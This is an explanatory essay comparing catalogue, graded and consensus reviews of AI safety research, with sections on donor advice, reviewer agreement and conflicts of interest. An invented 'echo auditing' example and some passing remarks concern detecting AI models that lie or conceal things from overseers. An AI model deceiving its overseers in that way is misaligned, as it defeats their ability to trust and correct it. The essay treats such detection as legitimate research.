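# Describing versus Grading Research in Reviews of the AI Safety Field

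## Three kinds of field review and what each is for

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction, or a capable system pursuing aims that nobody meant to give it. The researchers work in AI companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes, and publish in conference proceedings, company reports and posts on internet forums. No one reads all of it. A field review surveys a whole field's research over a period, usually a year, for people who can't read it all themselves.

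Different kinds of field review have developed because readers have different decisions to make. A student looking for a topic wants to know who is working on what, while a donor with $10,000 wants to know where to send it. An adviser to a minister mostly wants to know which claims have evidence behind them, and would rather not have to settle disputes between experts. A catalogue review lists and describes work without ranking it. In a graded review, the authors say how good the work or the organisation is. In a consensus assessment, a large, formally appointed group states what its members can jointly accept about the evidence.

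### One agenda, written up three ways

Describing a piece of work means saying what it is, who does it and what they hope to achieve. Grading means stating a judgment that a piece of work, an approach or an organisation is succeeding or failing. Recommending, which is easy to confuse with grading, here means advising donors where to give next.

Suppose there is a research agenda (a line of work with shared aims or methods, often spread over many papers and organisations) called echo auditing. Its researchers put one question to an AI model in several hundred disguised forms and look for answers that clash, on the theory that a liar struggles to keep a story straight. Two groups work on it: a university team called Tarn Lab and a non-profit called Second Telling. A catalogue entry might run:

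> In echo auditing, researchers ask a model the same question in many disguised forms and flag contradictory answers. The theory of change is that concealment is hard to keep up across hundreds of phrasings, so contradictions give overseers a warning that takes little effort to get. The general approach is behavioural. Groups working on it include Tarn Lab and Second Telling, and an estimated 6 to 15 people work on it full-time. The work has produced nine papers and drawn one critique, about false alarms.

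The layout follows a real entry, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. "Theory of change" is the field's phrase for the story of how the work would end up reducing risk. A grader would write something else:

> Echo auditing began well and has stalled. In the first paper, the method caught 70% of planted lies in a small model. The figure fell to 30% on a model ten times larger, and none of the later papers explains why. Second Telling does the better work of the two groups because only it reports how often the method flags honest models. We doubt that the method will work on the strongest models.

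And an adviser to donors:

> I recommend giving to Tarn Lab this year rather than Second Telling. Second Telling has two years of spending in the bank, and a large foundation has promised to cover the third. Tarn Lab needs $60,000 of computing time for a test on a much larger model, which would show whether anybody should continue this work. No one else has offered to pay for it.

All three passages can be right at once, even though the money goes to the group with the lower grade. The grade is about finished work, while the recommendation also depends on reserves, what other funders will do, and what one more dollar would buy. A grader can grade very well without knowing any of that. A donor who treats the grade as a recommendation will tend to fund whoever needs the money least. Someone at Second Telling could make the opposite mistake and read "do not give" as an insult.

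### The three main series

Larks, a pseudonymous author on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good), published a graded review every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks wrote for donors who already took AI risk seriously, with the stated aim of comparing each organisation's output over the year with its budget, much as a securities analyst assesses companies. In an early edition, Larks admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science", and instead weighed output against resources subjectively and donated accordingly. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a response to the fifth edition, calls summarising a whole year of research heroic and says that drawing theses and donation advice from the summaries is much harder still.

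The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety is a catalogue review with three editions, for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Gavin, who posts on the forum LessWrong as technicalities, presented the first as mostly a big index of active research agendas. He reasoned that nobody can improve an allocation of resources without knowing the current one. He said that, unlike "the late Larks reviews", it was not mainly meant to direct donations. The third edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), is for people who want to look up what is happening, new researchers choosing among their options, and anyone who needs to find the right person to ask. The label "shallow" is fair, because the reviewers were not specialists in most of the roughly 70 agendas and spent about two hours on each entry.

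The International AI Safety Report is a consensus assessment written for governments. It began at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared evidence base on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it, and each full edition has drawn on at least about 100 experts. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in January 2025. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February 2026. Its stated aim is to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

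Both full editions decline to recommend specific policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* can still say that a safeguard works badly, because its listed tasks include evaluating methods for mitigating risks.

As of 5 December 2026, neither continuing series appears to have a newer edition. The last two editions of the International AI Safety Report came out in January and February, so a new one is not expected yet. Two shorter updates came out between them, and the second is also online as the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025). The third Shallow Review covered work up to 30 November 2025 and came out within weeks, so a fourth on the same timetable would be due about now. However, one of the team said in reply to a reader's comment that they were thinking of replacing the annual review with a continuously updated one.

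Two related documents appeared in July 2026. A United Nations scientific panel, which Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair, released a preliminary assessment of AI's opportunities and risks, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a different kind of joint text, one that recommends research topics.

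### Describing also takes judgment

People who compile a catalogue must decide what to include and which heading to put it under. Most of these decisions are hard to see from the finished list, and the catalogue can look neutral because its compilers don't rank the entries.

Arb Research collected more than 2,000 links for the 2025 Shallow Review and kept about 700, though elsewhere the review gives the figures as more than 3,000 and about 800. On either count, the reviewers left out roughly two thirds to three quarters of what they had collected. Some of those decisions were easy, since a search for "alignment" also turns up papers on sequence indexing, which use the word in an unrelated sense. Others must have been harder. A language model did the first round of filtering but systematically omitted things, so the team went through a more cautiously filtered list by hand.

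The scope and search method excluded more work before anyone looked at a link. Arb Research restricted the review to technical work on preventing large unintended harms from future AI systems, which excludes misuse, policy, strategy and standards. The team searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and added everything by about 120 known safety researchers. This search could easily miss a relevant paper by an academic who uses other vocabulary and isn't one of the 120. The reviewers concede that they mostly catch work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about, and warn that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence against either. The warning matters because readers may assume that a list of 700 items is complete.

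Counts taken from a catalogue need the same care, because they depend on how hard the reviewers searched as well as on the size of the field. The Shallow Review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research put the field's growth at around 20% a year and explained that the team had also looked harder. At that rate, 200 links would have become about 290 by 2025, so most of the increase probably reflects the reviewers' effort.

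Reviews also group research. Gavin sorted the 2023 edition into four parts: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. By 2025 the main division was between "black-box" methods, which work from a model's behaviour, and "white-box" methods, which look at its internals. The team had tried having an AI system rebuild the categories from the papers but was unimpressed by the results, so people chose the categories. The reviewers also tagged each agenda with the problems it might help to solve if it succeeded. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 under the difficulty of building an AI that accepts correction. The second problem may be neglected, but the list of problems comes from one researcher's 2023 post and belongs to one view of the field,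 and someone with another view would have listed other problems and found different gaps. The page labels its problems "noncanonical".

Reviews tend to group research according to the decision their readers face. Larks sorted mainly by organisation, because donors give to organisations. The Shallow Review sorts by agenda, which suits a researcher looking for a topic. The International AI Safety Report has chapters on capabilities, kinds of risk and ways of managing risk. The same paper on detecting deception could count towards a non-profit's record in Larks's review, appear among a dozen similar papers in the Shallow Review, and support half a sentence about safeguards in the International AI Safety Report.

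Official reviews have the problem of selection too. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. This excluded bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed. They reasoned sensibly that evidence about frontier risks is especially uncertain and that the United Nations panel was taking up the broader concerns. Still, an official who compares the two tables of contents could easily suppose that the experts had stopped worrying about privacy.

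Nor do catalogue authors always stick to cataloguing. In the same introduction where he said that directing donations was not the main purpose, Gavin suggested that readers consider giving to Manifund (a funding platform), MATS (a research training programme) or the Long-Term Future Fund. That is a funding recommendation, if a brief one. (In 2025 the editorial opinions went into a separate essay.)

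### What remains open

One real advantage of description is that the people described can correct it. After the 2025 edition came out, a commenter from AE Studio, a company whose research had an entry, pointed out that the three papers listed under its name had titles that matched no real work, although the links led to real papers. The same entry listed a critique that didn't exist. The commenter could settle the matter by supplying the right titles. Nobody can settle a dispute over a judgement like "has stalled" that way, so the first question about graded reviews is whether readers can trust the graders. The people best able to judge specialised research are often its authors' colleagues, friends or funders.

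Graders may also hold back their opinions. Entries in the 2023 Shallow Review included a line for five criteria from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, among them operational security and commitment to the common good. Gavin declined to score anyone, so the line shows a question mark. He explained that he wasn't trying "to throw shade" and wanted to remind readers how little researchers know about one another. That is a good reason to leave a score blank, but readers can't distinguish it from a reviewer keeping a low opinion private, since both would produce the same question mark.

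The third question is whether joint drafting weakens verdicts. If a committee reviewed echo auditing, its members might agree on a sentence such as "the method can detect concealment in small models, though its reliability in larger ones remains uncertain". That sentence is defensible, but it is a two-sided entry, pairing one strength with one limitation without saying which matters more. A government official reading it would not learn that the detection rate had fallen from 70% to 30%, or that some members privately thought the approach was finished. Blunting, as used below, is this loss of strength or specificity between what individual experts believe and what their joint text says. Finding out whether it happens in real assessments, and how much, requires evidence about both the experts' own views and the text they signed.

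## Grading research and recommending where to give

Larks used much the same procedure each year. He collected the year's papers, judged them one at a time, compared each organisation's output with its budget, and estimated how long its money would last.

### From papers to a grade

The 2021 edition covered papers from December 2020 to the end of November 2021. Larks discussed papers written by people from several organisations under the first author's organisation, so a group whose staff mostly joined other people's projects would look less productive than it was. Missing a paper has the same effect. One reader asked why neither the 2020 nor the 2021 edition mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when the world is too complicated for any of its models to be right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works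 on the mathematics of AI safety, had named the theory among its most interesting public work of 2020. Larks replied that he perhaps should have included it.

Larks wrote a paragraph on most papers explaining the idea, often with his opinion, and used no scoring scale. In 2018 he reviewed a paper in which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that nobody can infer people's preferences from their behaviour alone if those people may be irrational in unknown ways. Larks called the basic point quite trivial but thought the paper excellent, because it also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. He thought a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on technologies that might destroy civilisation by default, added little that was new. Readers can check reasons like these against the papers more easily than they can check a bare score.

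He admitted that he had not generally checked the proofs and that he trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly. He also noted that, as a non-expert, he found mathematical papers much harder to evaluate than papers written in words, though he thought the mathematical ones were much more valuable. His grades were therefore probably less reliable for the mathematical papers.

A grader also has to decide what counts as good, and Larks was open about his views. He counted papers and left out outreach, partly because papers are easier to measure and partly because he thought progress depends on persuading AI researchers. He gave most strategy papers less credit than technical ones, considered whether other people would have done the work anyway, and had a mild preference for organisations outside the San Francisco Bay Area. He thought taking AI policy to the general public probably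 does more harm than good. Someone who believes the opposite could agree with Larks about every paper and still rank the organisations differently.

Comparing output with budgets was most useful when two organisations did similar work. In 2018, Larks compared the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, since both study several kinds of catastrophe and mostly write strategy papers. The Cambridge centre had a budget of about $1 million. The institute had only one full-time researcher and spent far less, but Larks wasn't sure that it had produced any less, so he donated to it. Organisations that do different work are harder to compare. Larks never published a method for weighing a theorem against a policy paper, and such a method seems hard to devise.

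Larks accepted that judging by past output favours established organisations. He thought that people who know the founders should pay for a new group and that strangers should donate once it has a record to examine, much as start-ups grow into public companies. He also worried that donors who back individuals they find brilliant end up funding good talkers and their own friends. This seems right for a reader with no contacts in the field, though it means a review of this kind will usually be late to spot a good new group.

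### How long the money will last

In 2018, Larks estimated an organisation's reserves, in years, as follows:

reserves = (cash and grants) / (next year's budget − committed annual funding)

Suppose a charity has $900,000 in cash and promised grants and plans to spend $1 million next year. A university has committed to paying $400,000 of the charity's costs every year, so the charity has to find the other $600,000 itself. Its reserves would last 900,000 / 600,000 = 1.5 years. A donor who divided by the whole $1 million budget would get 0.9 years, and the charity would seem to need money much sooner.

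The subtraction can mislead if it counts the same money twice. If the $900,000 already includes the university's $400,000 for next year, the charity has only $500,000 to cover the $600,000, and that $500,000 will last ten months rather than eighteen.

By 2021, Larks had dropped the subtraction and divided by the whole of the next year's budget. For 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, the result was $6.6 million / $3.6 million, or about 1.8 years. For AI Safety Support, which coaches people entering the field, it was $440,000 / $650,000, or about 0.7 years. AI Safety Support needed money sooner, but a donor can't tell from these figures which of the two does better work. Larks warned that the data behind even this simple calculation had many problems and that the results were only suggestive.

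Charities like large reserves because donors are fickle and a closed charity is expensive to rebuild. Donors would rather have their money spent, and Larks added that a charity with large reserves can ignore its donors and "go rogue". In 2018 he was sceptical of charities that wanted more than a year's spending in the bank, and by 2021 his limit was about 18 months. He also argued that a charity that wants more reserves than its donors will fund may cut its activities to make the money last. Donors then decide that a less active charity needs even smaller reserves, and the cycle repeats until the charity's budget is zero and the money has gone to groups that spend it faster. Larks seemed fairly relaxed about this outcome, though it would be worse if the over-cautious charity also did the best research.

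### Research that outsiders can't read

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It published almost nothing that year and expected to spend about $4.8 million the next. Anyone who applied Larks's method mechanically would have divided almost no output by one of the largest budgets in the field and given MIRI a very low grade, without knowing whether the research was any good.

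Larks found secrecy about research very awkward. Some safety research could help people build dangerous systems, and he didn't want researchers to publish such work early just to please donors. But a charlatan would also say "trust us, it's important and secret". An organisation might publish nothing because it had failed to produce anything publishable, because its staff enjoyed thinking they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something bad.

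Larks considered some ways donors could support an organisation that kept its research secret. They could trust researchers whose morals were impeccable and well understood, but he didn't think this was true of MIRI, or of many other organisations. Large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but if MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not told him. He also wondered whether employees might leak news of wrongdoing while protecting dangerous ideas. He stopped giving to MIRI, which he had supported for many years and whose earlier work he considered groundbreaking. He said he could not donate in good faith without more disclosure, and he also mentioned MIRI's large budget and reserves.

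Reviews should separate the grade from the funding recommendation when the grader can't read the research. The grade should be left blank, because the grader has no evidence either way. A donor still has to decide where to give, and an outsider can reasonably choose a group whose work is open to inspection. A donor who has read the secret work may reasonably fund the group that produced it instead.

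Readers of a graded review can end up in the position Larks was in with MIRI. In 2018 he wrote that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had told him things he couldn't disclose that might have affected his conclusion. In 2021 he gave to a fund whose public disclosure he called weak, because of what it had shown him privately. Having an insider like Larks read private material and vouch for it may be the best arrangement available, but readers then have to rely on his judgment and honesty because they can't check his reasons.

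Secrecy also affects finances. In 2021, Oxford University had temporarily banned its Future of Humanity Institute from fundraising, and the institute couldn't share financial information. Larks could still read its papers and praised several highly, but he couldn't say what they had cost.

### A good grade and a good donation

Larks said that his comparison of output with budget gave a sense of an organisation's average cost-effectiveness. Donors need to know its marginal cost-effectiveness, which is what it would achieve with the next dollar.

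Suppose the two invented groups working on echo auditing each spent $400,000 last year. Second Telling produced four good papers, at an average cost of $100,000, and Tarn Lab produced two, at an average of $200,000, so Second Telling was twice as cost-effective on average. Suppose also that a donor has $60,000 to give. Second Telling's next three years are already paid for, so unless it expands, it wouldn't spend the donation until the fourth. Tarn Lab would spend the money immediately on a test that it can't otherwise afford. If that test is as valuable as one good paper, Tarn Lab would produce the equivalent of a good paper for $60,000, which is less than either group's average cost.

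The result depends on what other funders do. If there is an even chance that somebody else would pay for Tarn Lab's test, the donation buys half a paper in expectation, or one paper per $120,000. This slightly understates the donation's value, because the other funder could then spend the money on something else. Tarn Lab would still be a better choice than Second Telling, but a third group that could turn $100,000 into a good paper straight away might be better than both.

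Larks did consider what an extra donation would do when he chose where to give, using information about funding and hiring that a list of papers doesn't show. In 2018 he praised the research of the Future of Humanity Institute, but noted that it had to raise the money for a researcher's entire contract in advance, which made each new researcher expensive to fund. He gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which had impressed him and, he thought, had more room for extra money. He also compared two small groups by their plans for growth. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute wanted to make its part-time staff full-time, while AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, wanted to hire new people. Larks considered making existing staff full-time much less risky, and thought AI Impacts could already afford to try hiring.

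He put his own choice at the end of the review in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so that readers could make up their minds first. In 2021 he began that passage by reminding readers that he had many conflicts of interest and that nobody should treat his choice as a recommendation. He then wrote that many of the organisations doing the best research were not attractive places to donate, because many were for-profit companies or already had strong financing for their plans, and others disclosed too little for him to evaluate them.

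After a year of grading research, Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which mainly makes grants to researchers, including individuals working on safety. He wanted it to have enough money that skilled people could count on making a career out of its grants. His second choice would probably have been the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups.

Larks also supported the fund with answers from the organisations he contacted that year, which he had asked what group, other than themselves, they would most like to see receive money. The LTFF won by a wide margin. Some respondents may have hoped for a grant from it, though Larks thought their share of any extra donation would be too small to matter much. He was more concerned that the question favours well-known and socially central groups, and that organisations friendly with him were more likely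 to answer.

### Newer advice for donors

Since Larks's last edition, donors have had other guides. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a blogger who writes mostly about AI, drew on his experience as a recommender in two rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn set up the fund so that others would make his donation decisions. Mowshowitz gives each organisation two labels. One is his confidence that it is at least a good pick, and the other is how much money it could use. Low means less than about $250,000 would fully fund it, medium means between that and about $2 million, and high means more than $2 million.

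Because Mowshowitz labels confidence and funding needed separately, he can rate an organisation highly without suggesting that it needs money. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gets "high" for confidence and "none right now" for funding needed. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, gets "high" on both and is his first choice overall, although he discloses that he has ties to it. He also says he didn't have time to investigate all the promising applicants seriously. Even "low" confidence is praise, since most organisations would not make the list at all.

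Mowshowitz also thinks that donors can take marginal reasoning too far. If they give only where the next dollar does most good, an organisation can attract money by leaving its best project unfunded and spending what it has on lesser ones. An organisation that keeps its costs low, or funds its core work first, gets no reward for doing so. He therefore recommends some retrospective funding, in which donors reward exceptional past work without asking the people who did it to prove themselves again every year. In 2018, Larks similarly intended to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done.

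In the invented example, Second Telling is the prudent organisation. If every donor passes it over because it has savings, its managers will learn to save less. This harm is real but hard to estimate, and it depends on charities noticing donors' behaviour and adjusting to it. A foundation that provides a third of a group's budget can't ignore the problem, but a single small donor mostly can, because they probably won't change anyone's incentives.

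The 2025 guide is still the latest full edition. In *Giving Tuesday*, posted on 1 December 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he had not had time to renew it and offered a shorter update instead. The same post contains a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, his small policy organisation, which campaigns against a US shipping law and has nothing to do with AI safety. The letter is a good example of the information an adviser needs about marginal value. With $250,000, Balsa could carry on much as it is and hire an editor. With $650,000, it could grow as fast as its staff think realistic, and they list the price of each addition, such as about $150,000 for a national security analyst. Few reviewers could work out these numbers from an organisation's publications.

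Part of the update concerns Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that Lightcone Infrastructure runs. According to the platform's *The commons without the tragedy*, donors can defer to grant evaluators with strong track records and split a project's cost with other funders who want it to happen. Splitting the cost openly should reduce guesswork about what others would have paid for, at least among participating funders.

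A donor who lets a fund decide where to give still has to choose the fund. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income, counted more than a dozen organisations that evaluate charities or make grants with impact in mind, and some of them give conflicting advice about the same cause. Until 2023 it chose among them by factors such as reputation and whether their stated approach suited its donors, but since then it has evaluated the organisations itself.

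Two of the funds it examined in 2023, the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund, work on catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The grantmaking adviser Longview runs the Emerging Challenges Fund, and the evaluators also looked at Longview's other grants because they expected a donation to the fund to free some of Longview's money for those. They listed serious limitations in their work on the LTFF, including conflicts of interest, limited access to information and their own lack of expertise. They still recommended the LTFF, partly because they knew of no clearly better option for reducing such risks, so their recommendation is weaker than the word "recommended" alone may suggest to a donor.

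*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* dates the last evaluations of both funds to 2023 and lists new ones among the team's next priorities. A fund can change a lot in two years. The method is also fairly coarse. In *Evaluating Evaluators 2024*, the team compared two animal welfare funds, could not justify ranking either above the other on marginal cost-effectiveness, and kept recommending both. Those evaluators had more access and time than Larks could have had for any one organisation. Since they couldn't separate two funds, readers should probably be wary of fine distinctions among twenty research groups.

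Funding advice also goes out of date faster than a grade does, because a group's finances can change while the quality of its published papers stays the same. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the AI company Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and non-profits are preparing to expand. If much of that money reaches AI safety, a group that was short of funds in 2025 may soon have more than it can spend.

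### Would another expert give the same grade?

All of this assumes that the grade is sound. A simple way to test a grade is to have a second expert grade the same work independently. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, have done this twice on a large scale.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment, from 2021. The conference received 9,122 submissions. The organisers picked 10% of them at random and sent each to two committees with different reviewers and different senior people in charge. The reviewers did not know the authors' names or that a second committee existed. After early withdrawals and rejections for breaking the rules, 882 papers remained for the analysis.

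The two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0%. Both committees rejected most papers, accepting 22.7% on average, so they would often have agreed by chance. If each had accepted that share at random, they would be expected to disagree on 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Their actual disagreement rate was about a third lower.

| Measure | Actual committees | Committees choosing at random |
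|---|---|---|
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 14.9% | 22.7% |
| Papers picked as highlights that the other committee did not pick | 88.8% | 96.9% |

The second row has the result that people remember. The two committees made 401 acceptances, and in 203 cases the other committee rejected the paper, so about half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process. The figure in the third row is better because rejections are more common. The improvement over chance is again about a third, so the figure does not show that reviewers are especially good at recognising weak papers.

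The last row is the most worrying for a donor. One committee chose 29 papers to highlight with talks and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Reviewers picked highlights partly for their interest to a broad audience, which is a matter of taste, so the figure probably overstates how much they disagreed about scientific quality. Still, someone making a single donation wants to find the very best group, and the committees agreed least about the papers at the top.

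Some of the disagreement was mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted borderline decisions as agreement, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. They also showed senior reviewers the other committee's discussion. Reviewers called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%. Sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but they reached opposite conclusions.

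Discussion made little difference to how closely the two committees agreed. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 at first and 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had talked. (A correlation of 1 would mean the scores moved perfectly together, and 0 that they were unrelated.) The authors' replies may also have affected the results slightly, because some authors put much more effort into answering whichever committee seemed friendlier.

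The first experiment, described in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), gave similar results. Cortes and Lawrence divided the reviewers at random into two committees, and both reviewed the same set of about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to the 2014 conference. The committees disagreed on 25.9% of these papers. The conference grew more than fivefold before the second experiment, but the reviewing did not become noticeably more arbitrary.

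In a survey of authors at the 2021 conference, people who had written several papers together disagreed about a third of the time over which paper was better. They knew the work far better than any reviewer could, so more careful reading alone can't eliminate disagreement about a paper's merits.

Grant reviewers are arguably closer to Larks's readers, since they have to predict what a group will do with money. Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 across six research areas at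 the Austrian Science Fund. At 0.3, more than two thirds of the variation comes from who read the application, or from chance.

Agreement is not always so low. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers for a large European fellowship scheme, both before and after they discussed the applications. Schemes with different rules and statistics are hard to compare, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts never agree.

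Choosing better reviewers would probably not raise agreement much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to test whether agreement was related to reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, the research area, or the depth of the review. Several of these were related to agreement, but most of the effects were small. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, greater expertise made no real difference. Pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a weaker application deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. The NeurIPS highlights show the same pattern, though some of the gap here comes from where the funding line fell, because a weak application can get very different scores and still be below the line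 both times.

These studies apply only partly to grades for organisations, which have the large advantage of resting on many papers, so random errors tend to cancel out. If a reader's score for a single paper is typically off by 2 points out of 10, and the errors are independent, the average over 16 papers will typically be off by only half a point (2 divided by the square root of 16). This helps less than it seems to, because organisations' averages also lie closer together than the scores of individual papers. Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that go in the same direction every time. If Larks was 2 points too harsh on strategy papers in general, he was 2 points too harsh on an organisation that publishes nothing else, however many of its papers he read.

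In other respects Larks had a harder job than the conference reviewers. Nearly every NeurIPS paper had at least three reviewers, and someone senior weighed their opinions. Larks mostly worked alone in his spare time, knew whose work he was reading, and was friends with some of the researchers. Grading a whole research agenda is even further from what these experiments tested. The grader has to judge whether the line of work will make future AI systems safer. Nobody can check that for years, and experts who agree that a paper is sound may disagree completely about it. They therefore seem unlikely to agree more about agendas than about papers.

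Two graders who trained in the same place and share the same assumptions could agree about everything and still be wrong, so agreement doesn't show that their grades are accurate. *Registered report protocol* points out that some disagreement is desirable when reviewers bring different expertise. It also quotes a literature review that found peer review to be, at best, a weak predictor of later research performance.

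Nobody seems to have run a two-committee experiment on AI safety organisations, though a small one would be inexpensive. Whoever commissions a graded review could ask two people to grade the same ten organisations independently, and publish both sets of grades. Until someone does, a donor would probably do best to treat adjacent grades as ties and choose between the tied organisations based on which need the money.

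## Handling reviewers' conflicts of interest

It is hard to find two people in AI safety who could grade the same ten organisations independently. Most people able to judge a paper on detecting deception in AI models have written one. They have probably worked with some of the authors, and they may depend on grants from the same foundation. People without such ties usually know too little about the subject.

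A conflict of interest is a tie of money, employment, friendship or reputation between a reviewer and the work under review. In a small field, a reviewer can have such a tie through the site that publishes the review. When Larks posted his 2021 review on LessWrong, the site's moderators featured it, and someone from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site, asked him to use the organisation's full name. Nobody behaved badly, but Lightcone was publishing a review that covered it.

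### Money, jobs, friends and theories

Suppose a reviewer of echo auditing, the invented agenda, owns shares in a company that sells the method, so she gains from a favorable review. Ties like this are the easiest to record and check. A shared funder is harder to interpret. If one foundation funds both the reviewer and Tarn Lab, she gains nothing from the lab's success and may even compete with it for the next grant, but she has some reason not to say that the foundation wasted its money.

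Working for an organization gives a reviewer inside knowledge as well as loyalty. A former employee of Second Telling may know that its best result took forty attempts, which no outsider could learn from the paper, but she may also hope to work there again. Disclosure forms mostly miss friendships, because friendship leaves no paperwork and people disagree about when it begins.

Commitment to a theory can distort judgement as well. Someone who has argued for ten years that behavioural tests can't catch a competent liar will probably find echo auditing weak, and will earn nothing by saying so. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC (2024), which assesses climate research for governments, calls this bias. It reserves the term "conflict of interest" for cases where a person could gain directly and materially, and it deals with bias by putting people with different views on the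 same team. The distinction is useful but less clear for researchers, because a theory's standing affects who gets the next job or grant.

### What Larks told his readers

Near the top of the 2021 edition, Larks told readers to read his section on conflicts of interest. He explained that he had held very demanding standards and had criticised other people for being lax. This had been easy for him because he had very few conflicts. During 2021 he had accumulated many, and another ethical constraint, which he did not describe, prevented him from disclosing them all individually. He therefore told readers to assume that he could be conflicted on "any and all reviewed organisations".

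Larks's disclosure was honest and much better than silence. Readers who see it can trust the whole review less, check Larks's reasons against the papers, and look for a second opinion before donating. But they can't tell from it which grades to distrust, or whether a given tie would make Larks too kind or too harsh.

Suppose a reviewer who used to work at Second Telling gives it 8 out of 10 and gives Tarn Lab 7. A reader who knows about the job might take a point off Second Telling's grade and treat the two groups as equal. If the review warns only that the reviewer could have a tie to either group, the reader has no reason to adjust one grade more than the other, and Second Telling stays ahead. Such a general warning lowers confidence in every grade without changing the order, which is mostly what a donor choosing between two groups cares about.

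Readers can sometimes investigate a reviewer's ties themselves, but most of Larks's readers couldn't look up his employer or grants because he writes under a pseudonym.

The reviewer could have published the conflicts he was free to discuss, but listing the organisations with which he had no conflict would have revealed the others by elimination. If he had promised someone confidentiality, a blanket warning may have been the most he could say in public. He might still have given the full list in confidence to someone readers trusted, or asked someone else to grade the organisations concerned. Instead, he added a warning and kept much the same procedure he had used when he had few conflicts.

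### Who pays for and writes the other reviews

Arb Research discloses in one line that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety research, paid for the 2025 Shallow Review. It also thanks more than 30 people by name for expert feedback, sources, advice or other help, including several who work on agendas in the review. One is Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda has its own entry.

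This is more useful than Larks's warning, because a reader can compare the names with the entries. The reader still can't see who commented on which entry, or what changed as a result. Since the review doesn't rank anyone, a conflict would mostly affect what it includes. A researcher who helps with the entry on her own work can make it more accurate, but she can also fail to mention the most damaging critique, and few readers would notice.

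Readers also can't tell from the funding line whether Coefficient Giving's grantees got fuller entries than non-grantees. Arb Research has published its data, so an outsider could test this by comparing the number of papers and critiques in their entries. A gap would not prove favouritism, since groups with more money also publish more, but it would be a reason to look more closely at those entries.

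The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists an affiliation for each of its more than 30 writers. Some come from organisations that do the kind of work the report assesses, such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, who has final responsibility for the text, also has a research approach to defend, because his affiliations include LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own.

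Five organisations both employ a writer and appear among the civil society reviewers: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Different staff may have done the writing and reviewing, but counting all the civil society reviews as outside checks still overstates how independent some of them are.

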